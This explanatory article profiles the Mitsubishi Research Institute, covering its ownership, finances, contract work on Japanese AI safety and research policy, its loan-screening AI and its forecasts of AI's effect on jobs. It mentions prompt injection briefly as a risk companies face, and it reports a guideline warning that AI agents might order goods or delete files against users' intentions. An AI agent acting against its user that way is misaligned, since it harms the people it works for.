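# Mitsubishi Research Institute and Japanese AI policy and foresight

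## What is the Mitsubishi Research Institute, and who pays for its work?

The Mitsubishi Research Institute (MRI, 三菱総合研究所) is a Japanese think tank and consultancy with headquarters in Nagatachō, the Tokyo district that houses the parliament and the prime minister's office. It does research and consulting for ministries and companies, publishes forecasts and policy proposals under its own name, and owns most of a subsidiary that builds and runs computer systems, chiefly for banks and card companies. Every part of the business involves AI. MRI studies AI policy for the government, forecasts how AI will affect Japanese jobs, and sells AI products. Readers often confuse it with Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting, a separate company that belongs to the banking group Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group (MUFG).

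### Origins and owners

Twenty-seven companies funded MRI's founding in 1970 to mark the centenary of Mitsubishi, the family of industrial, trading and financial firms. According to Mitsubishi Research Institute's *有価証券報告書* (2023), its annual securities report, four of them took the largest stakes, all equal: Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Mitsubishi Bank, the trading house Mitsubishi Corporation and Mitsubishi Electric. The firm opened that May with capital of 500 million yen. Its stated business was surveys and analysis, contract research and consulting, and data processing, which still broadly describes its work.

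MRI listed on the second section of the Tokyo Stock Exchange in September 2009, selling a million new shares at 2,200 yen each. It moved up to the first section a year later and has traded on the Prime market, the exchange's top tier, since April 2022. The founding group kept a large stake. Mitsubishi Research Institute's *半期報告書* (2026), the half-year report, shows that eight of the ten largest shareholders at March 2026 were Mitsubishi companies. Together they owned about 34% of the shares, and the largest stakes among them were those of Mitsubishi Corporation and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, at 6.07% each. The other two shareholders were a trust bank account that holds shares for outside investors (7.77%) and the staff's shareholding association (4.97%). MRI has no parent company and no single firm controls it, but the eight Mitsubishi companies have just enough shares between them to block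 a merger or any other step that requires a two-thirds majority under Japanese company law, if they vote together.

MRI acquired its computer business in stages. In December 2004 it bought a quarter of Diamond Computer Service, a firm that had grown out of Mitsubishi Bank's computer department. It raised its stake to 60% in March 2005 and to 80% in December 2008, and renamed the firm Mitsubishi Research Institute DCS (DCS). MUFG holds the remaining 20%. Some reference works still give the outdated 60% figure. DCS writes and maintains software for banks, runs a data center in Chiba and sells a payroll service. In the year to September 2023 it had sales of 66 billion yen, more than half of the group's total. The group then had 4,428 staff, with 3,005 in IT services and 1,423 in the think tank and consulting arm.

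Combining research with a systems business is common in Japan. Nomura Research Institute, which dates from 1965 and came out of the brokerage Nomura Securities, does both on a large scale, as does Daiwa Institute of Research, part of the Daiwa Securities group. These are company think tanks, founded by corporate groups and funded by selling services. NIRA, which began in 1974 as the National Institute for Research Advancement, has an endowment, so it can choose a topic without first finding a client. MRI can do that only if it pays for the work out of its own earnings.

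### Where the money comes from

MRI had sales of 121.5 billion yen in the year to September 2025, slightly below the 122.1 billion of two years earlier. In April 2026 it forecast 125 billion for the year to September 2026 in its interim earnings summary, *2026年９月期 第２四半期（中間期）決算短信〔日本基準〕(連結)* (2026). The three-year plan it drew up in 2023 had aimed for 135 billion. Management has since described the year as one of restructuring.

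The half-year report breaks sales down by client, and the two halves of the company turn out to have almost entirely different customers. These are the figures for October 2025 to March 2026, in billions of yen:

| Client | Think tank and consulting | IT services | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bodies | 25.1 | 2.1 | 27.2 |
| Banks and card companies | 1.8 | 25.6 | 27.4 |
| Other companies | 6.7 | 11.3 | 18.0 |
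| Total | 33.6 | 39.0 | 72.6 |

Government bodies supplied 37% of the group's income but three quarters of the think tank's. The second figure matters more for judging MRI's research, since the people who write about AI policy work in the think tank.

The government's share of group sales over a full year is probably closer to a third than to 37%. The Japanese government's fiscal year ends in March and ministries want their reports by then, so MRI receives most of its government income in the first half of its own fiscal year. The group earned 6.9 billion yen of operating profit in January to March 2023, out of 8.7 billion for the full year, and lost 0.9 billion in the next quarter. Mitsubishi Research Institute put the government share of group sales for that full year at 30.9%.

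A single client of the group's IT business, Mitsubishi UFJ Nicos (MUFG's credit card company), accounted for 19.9 billion yen of sales in the year to September 2023, or 16.3% of the group's total.

MRI pays for the forecasts and proposals it publishes in its own name from its own research budget, without outside commissions. In the same year, it spent 1.25 billion yen on research and development in the think tank arm, about 2.5% of that arm's sales. This covered quarterly economic forecasts, studies of Japan's long-term future, research in fields such as health care and energy, and the development of new products. The work for which MRI is best known to the public is therefore a small part of its business financially, and clients, above all ministries, pay for the rest of the researchers' time.

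### How a contract study works

A contract study (委託調査) is research that a ministry or agency pays an outside firm to do, usually delivered as a report. The ministry writes a specification that sets out the questions, tasks and deadline, then invites bids. Japan's public accounting law makes open competition the default, but for research, officials usually score the technical proposal along with the price, or pick the best proposal first and then negotiate a contract with the firm that wrote it. The winner reads the literature, interviews experts, runs surveys and compares other countries' policies. It shows drafts to the officials in charge for comment. The ministry inspects and accepts the finished report around the end of March. It then publishes many of these reports on its website under the contractor's name.

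The contract often also includes acting as secretariat (事務局) to a panel of experts. The secretariat prepares the papers, arranges the meetings and drafts the summaries, but has no vote.

A recent job for the Cabinet Office has most of these parts in it. Japan sets its research policy through a Basic Plan for science, technology and innovation, which the government renews every five years. The fifth plan, of 2016, introduced Society 5.0, the government's name for a society that joins digital and physical systems to solve social problems (the earlier four being hunting, farming, industrial and information societies). The seventh plan began in fiscal 2026, and an expert panel under the government's science council had been working on it since December 2024. MRI's contribution is on record in Mitsubishi Research Institute's *第7期科学技術・イノベーション基本計画の策定及び第6期科学技術・イノベーション基本計画の進捗把握に関する調査・分析等の委託* (2026),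 the summary of its final report. The contract covered five tasks:

- research for the drafting of the seventh plan
- research on the targets and indicators the seventh plan should contain
- support for the government's innovation strategy
- monitoring of the targets and indicators in the sixth plan
- help with running the expert meetings

In work like this, the client sets the question. Mitsubishi Research Institute told investors that its main think tank work is done project by project, to specifications based on what the client asks for. The contractor controls most of the analysis and writes the first draft of everything, but the panel and then the Cabinet decide the policy. Before the report is accepted, the contractor negotiates over the draft with officials. Outsiders rarely see this stage, and a firm that hopes to win next year's tender has little reason to push back during it.

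A contractor that picks the foreign examples, proposes the indicators and writes up the discussion has a good deal of influence over what a busy panel considers. In the Cabinet Office job, MRI measured progress under the old plan and researched indicators for the new one. This was efficient because MRI knew which indicators had been hard to measure, but it also means that one firm's habits of thought can pass from plan to plan without anyone having chosen them.

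### Adviser, advocate and vendor

In February 2025, two months after the panel on the seventh Basic Plan started work, MRI published 14 proposals for the plan, aimed at keeping Japan among the world's leading players in research. Its press release, *三菱総合研究所、次期科学技術・イノベーション基本計画への 14の提言を発表* (2025), presents the firm's more than 20 years of work on studies of the Basic Plan as a credential. A skeptic would read this as a declaration of interest, and both readings seem fair.

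MRI also sells an AI loan-screening service, which it launched in December 2020. Its best-documented customer is Mebuki Financial Group, which owns the regional banks Joyo and Ashikaga. Mitsubishi Research Institute's *めぶきフィナンシャルグループで「審査 AI サービス」の実務適用開始* (2023) announced the start of live use on December 13, 2023, and describes how the service works. The service learns from past decisions by a lender's human screeners. For each new application, it computes the probability that the screeners would have approved it. Depending on that probability, the application is either approved immediately, with no human involved, or reviewed by people. MRI builds a separate system for each lender and connects it to the lender's existing loan software.

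MRI advertises that the service can approve 50 to 80% of applications automatically. At Mebuki it covers mortgages and unsecured car and education loans. In acceptance tests that began in November 2022, MRI found that more than 70% of cases could go through without a screener. The system was available throughout the tests and responded in under two seconds on average. These figures measure convenience, and the release gives no default rates or comparison of the machine's mistakes with the screeners'. A model that learns to reproduce a bank's past decisions will also reproduce the poor ones. Other customers by then included Mitsubishi's car finance company, a guarantee association for workers' loans, and 77 Bank in Sendai. MRI also has a job-matching service, JOBMINEs.

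MRI also recommends AI to Japan as a whole. Its proposal *【提言】 新・未来社会構想* (May 2025), which looks ahead to 2040, urges every worker to take AI as a partner. It also calls for medicine, care and public infrastructure to become much more productive by using digital technology.

In its 2023 annual report, Mitsubishi Research Institute (MRI) described research and proposals as the first step toward policy design, then systems development, and finally services it can sell. In April 2026, MRI told investors that it had strengths or a track record in at least 13 of the 17 strategic fields in which the government was planning more investment, including "AI and semiconductors", and that it expected the spending to raise demand for consulting. MRI therefore gains when the government decides to spend more on AI, and it is one of the firms that advise the government on such decisions.

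None of this proves that MRI has ever distorted a finding. Its commercial interest in AI is also mixed, since generative AI might let clients do for themselves the surveys and analysis they now pay MRI for, as the company warned in its 2023 report. Other people can check MRI's counts and forecasts when the method is published, but its recommendations that Japan use more AI need independent support because MRI sells AI.

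MRI addresses its independence in how it describes its proposals and in its rules for directors. Its 2023 annual report describes the proposals as self-directed work that rests on scientific evidence and aims to contribute to the main policies of government and to corporate strategy. *コーポレートガバナンス* (2025), MRI's governance report of December 2025, lists a board of eight under the chairman, Takashi Morisaki, with Kenji Yabuta as president. MRI classes all four outside directors as independent. Each month it reviews its dealings with organizations where directors hold other important posts, and a director with a stake in a transaction may not vote on it.

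These rules protect shareholders rather than research, and even for shareholders they allow quite close ties. One of the independent directors is chairman of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, and another is a former executive of MUFG and its main bank. MRI argues that both are independent because its work for each man's company comes to less than 2% of group sales. It also acknowledges that DCS has important business with MUFG, but judges that this does not affect the former executive's independence.

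### Japan's approach to AI

The Japanese government, which hires MRI, steers AI mainly through guidance. Since April 2024, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) have issued the AI Guidelines for Business, which companies follow voluntarily. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), set up in February 2024, publishes advice on how to test AI systems. In May 2025, Parliament passed the country's first general AI law, the AI Promotion Act, to encourage AI research and use. The act creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, calls for companies to cooperate with government policy, and allows the government to investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give guidance to those responsible. It contains no fines, so any penalties come from existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright,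 which still apply to AI. The act also required a national plan, and the Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan in December 2025, with the aim of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

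## What has it done for the Japanese government on AI and automated driving?

MRI's best-documented work for the government on AI is running the office of a working group on AI safety. In fiscal 2025, the year to March 2026, the group brought together companies, research institutes and ministries to work out how businesses can check that AI products are safe. MRI has also given the Cabinet Office data, draft targets and progress reviews for national research policy, some of them about AI. It had no vote in either role, but it had more influence over the content in the second.

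### The working group on AI safety evaluation

Japan AISI set up the group (事業実証WG, roughly "business demonstration working group") in March 2025 under its steering committee. Japan AISI's director chairs the committee, whose members come from the ministries and five partner institutions, according to Japan AISI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026). Japan AISI names MRI as the group's secretariat in a Cabinet Office paper and in its report on the group's first year, *事業実証WGの成果について* (2026).

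The working group's vision paper of June 2025 explains why Japan AISI wanted the group. Companies that used AI were running into false answers, leaks of personal data and prompt injection (attacks that insert hostile instructions into the text an AI system reads). Japan AISI argued that these companies had no clear measure of how much risk was acceptable or how much they had to do about it. The group's task was to build an evaluation framework that developers, sellers and users could all understand.

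According to Japan AISI's annual report, *AIセーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), the group aims both to make safety evaluation common practice and to promote the use of AI. Japan AISI expects the public to accept AI more readily once experts in each field publish guides and test results. This suits Japan's approach to AI safety, which Japan AISI's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes as mainly soft law, because a voluntary guide works only if companies see some advantage in following it.

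More than 30 organizations took part in the first year. They worked in four subgroups, two for particular fields and two for technical problems that all fields share:

| Subgroup | Leader | Main output for fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Ubie, a health technology company | Guide to evaluating AI in health services |
| Robotics | National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) | Guide to evaluating robots that use AI |
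| Data quality | IPA, the agency that houses Japan AISI | Updated guidebook on managing data, with a checklist |
| Conformity assessment | Japan AISI | Report on how to check AI against standards |

A field subgroup first chooses a realistic use of AI and lists what could go wrong. It then writes test scenarios and criteria, tries them with Japan AISI's software or in a mock setting, and turns the results into a guide.

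The healthcare subgroup finished first, with Japan AISI's *ヘルスケア領域におけるAIセーフティ評価観点ガイド*, dated April 3, 2026. The guide sets out the health care risks under each of the ten criteria that Japan AISI applies to AI in general, such as fairness, privacy and robustness. It also divides a product's life into five phases and lists what to check in each. The subgroup wrote the guide for companies with few specialists and released part of it in a format that they can load into an AI service. Japan AISI published sample prompts for running the evaluation that way.

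The guide is for companies that provide text-generating AI in products that do not count as medical devices, so it excludes the software that could harm patients most directly. The subgroup's leader also works in the industry that will use the guide. This brings in practical knowledge, but it means companies are helping to write the criteria they will use to assess themselves.

MRI's role was organizational. According to Japan AISI, experts from the participating companies hold the discussions, carry out the tests and write the guides, while Japan AISI and the secretariat support them. The two offices jointly presented a progress report in October 2025, Japan AISI's *事業実証WGの取組について* (2025), and the results the following March. Japan AISI also has its own team to plan and coordinate the group, so MRI did not set the program alone.

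Japan AISI has good reason to hire outside help. In March 2026 it had about 30 staff, including part-timers, and estimated that its American counterpart had about 60 and its British counterpart about 200. A secretariat that prepares meetings for such a small client can affect which questions get attention. But Japan AISI credits the healthcare guide to the subgroup, so it would be wrong to treat the guide as MRI's view of AI safety.

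It is unclear whether MRI is still the secretariat. Japan AISI's July 2026 organization chart shows the working group and the same four subgroups but lists no secretariat. The work is growing. Japan AISI compares its effort so far to making a ruler, and wants to start measuring AI systems with it from fiscal 2026.

In its January 2026 plan, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進*, METI called the AI Safety Institute's staff and budget weak and set out two new projects. One is to produce a guide and a testing tool for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The other is to produce three datasets, a program for testing AI models, and a certification scheme. The money passes through IPA to private contractors, which METI did not name.

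### Delivery robots and automated driving

The working group also gave MRI a limited connection to automated driving. In its first year, the robotics subgroup tested its criteria on a café robot and small sidewalk vehicles. AIST led this work with several robot makers, while MRI's documented role was as secretariat of the parent working group.

Since 2023, Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed remotely operated small vehicles on sidewalks. They may steer themselves if a human operator can take over at any time, and one operator has supervised up to four at once. How to divide responsibility between the machine, whose makers cannot control everything it does, and the remote operator remains unsettled.

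Yoshihiro Nakabo (中坊嘉宏, 2026), in *JAI-Trust ロボティクス分野の取り組み*, described how the subgroup approached it. The team ran two vehicles, AIST's hacobie and Panasonic's Hakobo, near a station on Tokyo's waterfront. The route was partly indoors and partly through a semi-outdoor area that the team treated as a public road. Three of the criteria concerned the vehicle:

- whether people nearby could predict what it would do next
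- whether it read its surroundings sensibly
- whether it kept a safe margin when it was unsure

The other three concerned the operator: whether alerts came in time, whether the operator could tell when to step in, and whether someone could explain afterward what had happened. The team then planned awkward situations, such as traffic cones in the way, a group of people with just enough room to pass, a slow walker ahead, and a blind corner.

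When the vehicles came to a cone, hacobie steered around it by itself, while Hakobo stopped and alerted its operator, who drove it around the cone. The team saw no notable difference between the two and nothing that felt wrong about either. Nakabo did not report the number of runs, failures or interventions, so the trial shows that the criteria can be applied to a real vehicle but not which design is safer.

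The café trial exposed more weaknesses. A robot took an order, collected a drink and delivered it to a meeting room, while evaluators watched both normal runs and staged problems and wrote down every risk they noticed. When the team compared these notes with its criteria, it found three areas that the criteria covered poorly:

- **Exceptions during operation:** the robot might interrupt the wrong meeting, or fail to get a door opened.
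- **Changes in the building:** an outdated map might lead to a collision.
- **People's reactions:** someone might fall after being startled, or lose patience with the robot.

The subgroup also used ChatGPT for part of a risk analysis, which cut about half a day's work to a few minutes. People prepared the input and checked the result. For 2026, the subgroup planned longer trials of mobile robots on public roads, and possibly trials of industrial robots that work beside people.

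### Who wrote the AI Guidelines for Business

The AI Guidelines for Business are the best-known Japanese guidance on AI. METI and MIC jointly prepared the first version, which merged three older sets of guidelines. METI hired Boston Consulting Group, not MRI, to run its side of the work in fiscal 2023, as the firm's final report, *令和5年度 デジタル取引環境整備事業* (2024), shows.

Boston Consulting Group ran two panels. A study group of academics, executives, lawyers and consumer representatives, led by Toshiya Watanabe of the University of Tokyo, met three times between October 2023 and March 2024 to settle the general direction. A smaller working group, mostly lawyers, dealt with details such as definitions and the checklist. Neither panel had a member from MRI. The firm also summarized foreign principles on AI, including the European Union's ethics guidelines and the American government's framework for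 managing AI risk, and collected examples of how companies such as NEC and Fujitsu govern their own AI. MRI provides the same services on other contracts.

MIC had a separate contractor, which joined weekly meetings to keep the two ministries' drafts consistent. Boston Consulting Group did not name it.

Japan AISI has since joined METI in running the study group that updates the guidelines. The ministries issued version 1.1 in March 2025 and version 1.2 a year later. The annex to the latest version, METI and MIC's *AI事業者ガイドライン* (2026), adds examples of AI agents and "physical AI", including a self-driving car and a warehouse robot. It warns that an agent might order goods or delete files against its user's intentions. Japan AISI bases its own guides on the guidelines, so MRI's work for the institute helps companies apply guidelines that others wrote.

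### Research policy and the Basic Plan

MRI has had more influence over content in research policy. It has worked on several of the five-year Basic Plans, as its reports to the Cabinet Office confirm. Mitsubishi Research Institute's *第4期科学技術基本計画及び科学技術イノベーション総合戦略における科学技術イノベーションのシステム改革等のフォローアップに係る調査* (2014) followed up the fourth plan. Six years later MRI led a two-member consortium that reviewed the fifth. Its part of that review, Mitsubishi Research Institute's *第5期科学技術基本計画のレビュー及び次期科学技術基本計画の策定に関する調査・分析等の委託事業* (2020), included a survey of how far the idea of Society 5.0 had taken hold. Each report came from a contract for a single fiscal year. With the 2026 report on the sixth and seventh plans, they show that MRI has done this work repeatedly, but they do not document all of the more than 20 years it advertises.

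MRI's work on the seventh plan included setting meeting dates, testing the video link, putting out name cards and drinking water, and paying the experts' fees and travel costs.

Mitsubishi Research Institute had more influence through the evidence it supplied. The government wanted to choose which technologies to favor, and a working group on this met seven times between July and November 2025. The institute gave the Cabinet Office three main sets of data for the group. It counted venture capital deals in Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, and sorted fields by the number of deals and how fast that number was growing. It collected forecasts of market size for about ten fields, including AI and robotics. It also compared which technologies eight foreign governments (counting the EU as one) had chosen, and how.

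The first two sets tend to favor fields that are already popular. Venture capitalists follow fashion, and many of the market forecasts came from free reports by research firms, which have little reason to publish modest ones. A technology such as AI would do well on both measures even if Japan had no particular strength in it. MRI offered the data as reference material, and the working group also heard from experts, including at one session on AI. At two of the seven meetings, the group used nothing MRI had prepared.

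MRI came closest to shaping policy when it drafted indicators and targets for the new plan. It drew charts linking government programs to the results they should produce, made a long list of possible measures from these, and cut the list down. It took its headings mainly from an outline that the expert panel had discussed in September 2025. One heading was "AI for Science", the use of AI to speed up research, for which MRI proposed these targets:

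| Indicator | Latest figure | Draft target for 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's place in Stanford University's ranking of national AI strength, research and development only | 8th (2023) | 5th |
| Survey score for how far digital technology has changed research methods | 3.3 out of 10 (fiscal 2024) | 4.5 out of 10 |
| Certified AI education programs, basic level | 592 (2025) | 1,000 |
| Certified AI education programs, applied level | 366 (2025) | 800 |

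None of these directly measures whether AI has led to better science. Japan's place in the ranking depends partly on what other countries do. The survey score records opinions, and the number of programs shows how much teaching is offered rather than what students learn. MRI also left only placeholders for computing infrastructure and cooperation between universities and industry. The computing gap is serious because research with AI depends heavily on access to computers.

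The government could change or drop these proposals. The Cabinet adopted the seventh plan in March 2026, according to *生き残りかけ科学技術立国に 研究開発投資拡大など経団連提言* (2026), an article on the news site Keguan Japan.

MRI also drafted assessments of progress on 11 themes under the sixth plan. The theme closest to AI was the integration of digital and physical systems, the core of Society 5.0. MRI judged that the government was carrying out its policies steadily and that linking data had become easier in disaster prevention and smart cities. It relied largely on a list of government actions, such as founding the Digital Agency, adopting strategies and certifying university courses. This is weaker evidence of results than of activity. MRI acknowledged in general terms that policies take time to affect indicators and are sometimes only loosely connected to them.

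However, MRI also gave its client bad news, reporting that public and private research spending had reached only about 62.5 trillion yen three years into the sixth plan, which aimed for 120 trillion over five years.

### The 14 proposals

Separately from this contract work, MRI published its own proposals for the seventh plan in February 2025, arranged under three policy directions. First, Japan should use distinctive technology to make itself indispensable to other countries, because it cannot match the great powers in volume. Second, policymakers should start from people's well-being and ask what science can contribute, instead of starting from a technology and looking for a use. Third, universities and companies should reform a research system that has barely changed in 30 years, with more open cooperation and more use of DX. MRI also proposed programs that cut across ministries.

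MRI's explanation of the proposals mentions AI only once, in a note that innovation need not begin with an advanced invention such as AI or quantum technology. The panel's outline of September 2025 gave AI its own heading. It also had a heading for choosing strategic technologies and supporting them through to industrial use, which is closer to the technology-first approach that MRI had criticized.

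MRI and the panel both connected research with economic security and treated individual well-being as an ultimate goal. But the sixth plan already had a chapter on "the diverse happiness of each person", and MRI used almost the same phrase, so it may have been following the government on well-being. Other organizations were making similar arguments. Two weeks before MRI, the electronics industry association JEITA published its own recommendations for the plan in *産業競争力強化と Society 5.0 の実現に向けて* (2025), which called for strength in AI and semiconductors in an age of economic security.

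The timing is better evidence of possible influence than the similarities are. By late April 2025, less than three months after publishing its advice, MRI was preparing discussion material for the panel under contract and helping to run its meetings. It could have used this work to promote its own ideas, though nothing in the published record shows that it did. Demonstrating influence would require tracing an idea that only MRI had put forward through the panel's papers and into the plan.

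## How many Japanese jobs does it expect AI to affect, and how does it calculate this?

In September 2023, Mitsubishi Research Institute (MRI) estimated that digital transformation would save the labor of 9.7 million people in Japan by 2035, or about one worker in seven. It attributed at least 4.6 million of these to generative AI. The figures measure work that people would no longer need to do, not job losses. MRI still expected a shortage of 1.9 million workers, because the workforce would shrink and new industries would need staff. It has since projected a surplus of workers by 2040.

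### How MRI calculates the gap

Mitsubishi Research Institute (MRI) forecasts labor demand and labor supply separately, then subtracts one from the other. It explained the steps in a lecture in June 2019.

To estimate demand for workers, MRI wrote 15 scenarios for how AI, robots and connected sensors might change the economy, and estimated how each would affect output and employment. The scenario for white-collar work had by far the largest effect, with a loss of 2.1 million jobs, compared with 0.3 million for self-driving vehicles. The nine scenarios for existing industries gave a combined net loss of 4.5 million jobs. New industries such as virtual reality added 0.6 million, and supplying the AI and robots added another 0.7 million. MRI then combined the scenarios with its general economic forecast to estimate demand by industry and occupation.

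MRI estimated the supply of workers from the official population projections. It applied an employment rate to each age group of men and women, then distributed the workers across industries and occupations according to past trends. The gaps between supply and demand therefore show what would happen if people kept going into the same jobs while technology changed what employers wanted. They are not forecasts of unemployment, since some workers will anticipate the change and move to other jobs.

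Mitsubishi Research Institute (MRI) published its projections for 2030 in July 2018, and its chief economist, Yoko Takeda, presented them to a labor ministry council the following February. The slides for that meeting show a projected shortage of 1.7 million professional and technical workers, and surpluses of 1.2 million clerical workers and 0.9 million production workers, including those in transport and construction. These figures are changes relative to 2015, so they leave out any gap that already existed then. Overall, technology would eliminate 7.3 million jobs and create 4.0 million, while the labor supply would fall by 2.9 million, leaving a surplus of about 0.4 million workers.

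MRI also sorted occupations by the tasks they involve. It used O\*NET, the American government's database of 966 occupations, and chose 67 of its 212 attributes, such as originality and physical strength. It statistically reduced these to two scores, one for how routine a job is and one for how manual, and matched them to 232 occupations in the Japanese census. By this measure, 22% of Japanese workers did mainly non-routine work in 2015, compared with 34% in the United States and 45% in Britain. MRI expected the number of people doing routine desk work, such as bookkeeping, to fall from 18.8 million to 16.5 million by 2030. The scores are based on American jobs, so they will be inaccurate for Japanese jobs that involve different tasks from their American counterparts.

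In 2018, MRI expected AI to reach office work first, in the early 2020s, and robots to reach production later. This order looks right so far. MRI also expected the labor supply to decline by 2030, which so far looks wrong. Japan's labor force and the number of people in work both reached record highs in 2025, as more women and older people took jobs, according to *令和8年版「労働経済の分析」（労働経済白書）を読む*, a summary of the labor ministry's annual white paper by the consultant Ryuhei Noishi (野石龍平, 2026).

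### The 2023 balance

MRI's next projection started from 66.8 million people in work and broke down the change between 2020 and 2035 by cause. GX, or green transformation, is the Japanese policy term for the shift to a low-carbon economy.

| Change from 2020 to 2035 | Millions of workers |
|---|---|
| Older workers leaving | −22.8 |
| New graduates entering | +17.8 |
| Higher participation | +2.5 |
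| **Total supply** | **−2.4** |
| Workers needed to keep the economy going | +2.0 |
| Workers needed for GX | +2.7 |
| Workers needed for DX | +4.7 |
| Workers needed to rebuild the chip industry | +0.2 |
| Jobs lost through GX | −0.3 |
| Labor saved by DX | −9.7 |
| **Total demand** | **−0.5** |

MRI rounded each item to the nearest 100,000, so the items do not add up exactly to the totals. Supply falls by 1.9 million more than demand, which gives the shortage.

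The 9.7 million figure for the DX effect already includes generative AI's 4.6 million. MRI's chart labels it that way, and so does the magazine *College Management* (2026), which reprinted the balance unchanged in an interview with the MRI researcher Masashi Santo (山藤昌志). Adding the two figures would count generative AI twice and turn the shortage into a surplus of 2.7 million.

The shortage is a small difference between large numbers, so it depends heavily on how much labor AI saves. If everything else in the balance stays the same, a different figure for generative AI changes the gap as follows, in millions of workers:

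| Saved by generative AI | Saved by all DX | Gap in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 6.5 short |
| 2.3 (half MRI's figure) | 7.4 | 4.2 short |
| 4.6 (MRI's figure) | 9.7 | 1.9 short |
| 6.5 | 11.6 | balance |
| 9.2 (double MRI's figure) | 14.3 | 2.7 surplus |

An effect about 40% larger would be enough to remove the shortage, and MRI itself called 4.6 million a low estimate.

In practice, the other items in the balance would probably change too. MRI allowed for 4.7 million people to carry out DX, or roughly one for every two whose labor it saves. If further automation needed staff in the same proportion, the total saving would have to reach about 13.4 million before the shortage disappeared. The balance may also overstate the shortage, because it adds GX and DX workers separately when some people might be able to fill both needs. Santo told the magazine that GX jobs turn out to require many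 of the same skills as IT jobs, for instance because a factory has to measure its emissions before it can cut them.

On top of the shortage, MRI projected a labor mismatch of 4.8 million between industries and occupations, which would remain even if total labor supply and demand balanced. In December 2023, when MRI announced a trial of its job-matching service, it mistakenly called the 1.9 million shortage a "mismatch". This made the problem that the service addresses look smaller than MRI had estimated.

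### The newer estimate

Santo said in the 2026 interview that the 2023 projection had left out progress in AI agents and the effect of robots. Once MRI included them, its latest calculation showed an overall surplus of workers in 2040, though Santo gave no figure for it. As recently as May 2025, MRI had presented a worsening labor shortage as a problem for AI to solve.

A national surplus would not help every part of the country. An MRI study published in January 2026 divided Japan into 191 local economies: 22 around the largest cities, 49 around medium-sized ones and 120 others. The largest cities have many clerical and managerial jobs, which AI can partly take over, so MRI expects them to have too many workers. Elsewhere, more people do physical work in production and services, and MRI expects shortages to get worse.

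The interview also shows how much the effect can vary within one industry. MRI listed 23 tasks for a computer systems analyst and judged that generative AI could do nine of them, including fixing errors in code and training users. Those nine take up 50% of an analyst's working hours. For an IT project manager, it judged that AI could do two of 22 tasks, and those two take up 6% of the manager's hours. Project managers spend much of their day talking and negotiating with people. Santo said that the IT industry's need for people who only write programs was already declining, and that the boundary between human and machine work would keep moving.

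MRI identified these tasks with a method from a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock, who asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. Analysts would still spend some time on these tasks, so the 50% is better read as the share of an analyst's hours that AI could affect than as the share of analysts an employer could do without.

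### Why other forecasts differ

METI's forecast is the most important comparison, because the government uses it to plan education and training. *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）について* (2026) projects that the number of people in work will fall from about 67 million in 2022 to 63 million in 2040, with no large overall shortage of workers. It projects a surplus of about 4.4 million clerical workers and shortages of 2.6 million on-site workers and 3.4 million people to put AI and robots to use. The on-site shortage includes 2.1 million production workers, the group in which MRI had in 2018 forecast a surplus.

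The forecast shortage of AI workers is less convincing than the forecast surplus of clerical workers. METI calculated the shortage by adding up existing occupations, such as mechanical engineers and some kinds of IT engineers, and it expects demand for them to rise from 2.4 million to 7.8 million. But MRI thinks AI can already do half of a systems analyst's work, and at least one other forecaster expects a surplus of IT workers. METI may be right that Japan will need many more people who can apply AI, but they may not be the kinds of engineers it has today.

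METI also assumes that government policy succeeds. Its *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）と人材需給ミスマッチを踏まえた取組について* (2026) bases the estimate on real growth of 1.7% a year and a rise in domestic investment to 200 trillion yen. Without active industrial policy, the ministry expects growth of 0.1%. *Shimbun Akahata*, the Communist Party's newspaper, criticized this assumption in its Sunday edition of November 29, 2026. It also objected that METI simply compares what AI can do with what each job requires. The second criticism is only partly fair, because the research behind METI's model, *AI・ロボット技術と生産構造の変化* by Kyoji Fukao and colleagues (2025), also accounts for the falling price of AI and robots and how a company's size affects whether it adopts them.

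METI's forecast depends heavily on the speed of AI adoption. Noishi (2026) reports in *2040年、事務職は437万人余り、AI人材は339万人足りない* that METI estimates employers would want 15.3 million clerical workers in 2040 without generative AI, 10.4 million in the standard case, and 6.8 million if AI advances faster. If the supply of clerical workers stayed the same, the surplus in the faster case would be about 8 million instead of 4.4 million.

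Persol Research and Consulting and Chuo University projected twice the labor shortage for 2035 that MRI did in 2023. Chuo's Masahiro Abe (阿部正浩, 2025), in *今後の労働市場の動向について*, defines the shortage as the labor companies need minus the most that people in the labor market can supply. The team put it at 17.75 million hours a day, or 3.84 million workers, according to Jiji Press (時事通信, 2024), in *労働力、384万人不足 35年推計、働き方改革も影響*. The team expected 71.2 million people to be in work in 2035, including 3.8 million foreigners, while MRI's balance leaves 64.4 million. But it also expected each person to work 8.8% fewer hours a year. MRI's published balance is measured in people, so it does not show the effect of shorter hours, and it has no separate line for foreign workers.

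Two other forecasts are much further apart. Nomura Research Institute's *人的資本経営に求められる労働需給将来推計* (Sachi Matsuoka and Satomi Hayakawa, 2026) forecasts a shortage of about 11 million workers in 2040, most serious in essential jobs and outside the big cities. In *AIは誰の仕事を奪うのか*, Takuya Hoshino (星野卓也, 2026) of Dai-ichi Life Research Institute scored how far AI could replace each occupation and applied the scores to a forecast for 2050. If AI did not spread, Japan would be 15.7 million workers short compared with 2025. If only software AI spread, some occupations, including IT, would have a surplus of 8.2 million workers, while others would be short 5.5 million. If robots spread too, the overall surplus would reach 13.4 million.

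| Forecast | Target year | Overall balance |
|---|---|---|
| MRI, 2018 | 2030 | About 0.4 million surplus, relative to 2015 |
| MRI, 2023 | 2035 | 1.9 million short |
| Persol and Chuo, 2024 | 2035 | 3.84 million short |
| MRI, latest | 2040 | Surplus, size not given |
| METI, 2026 | 2040 | No large shortage |
| Nomura Research Institute, 2026 | 2040 | About 11 million short |
| Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, 2026 | 2050 | Between 15.7 million short and 13.4 million surplus |

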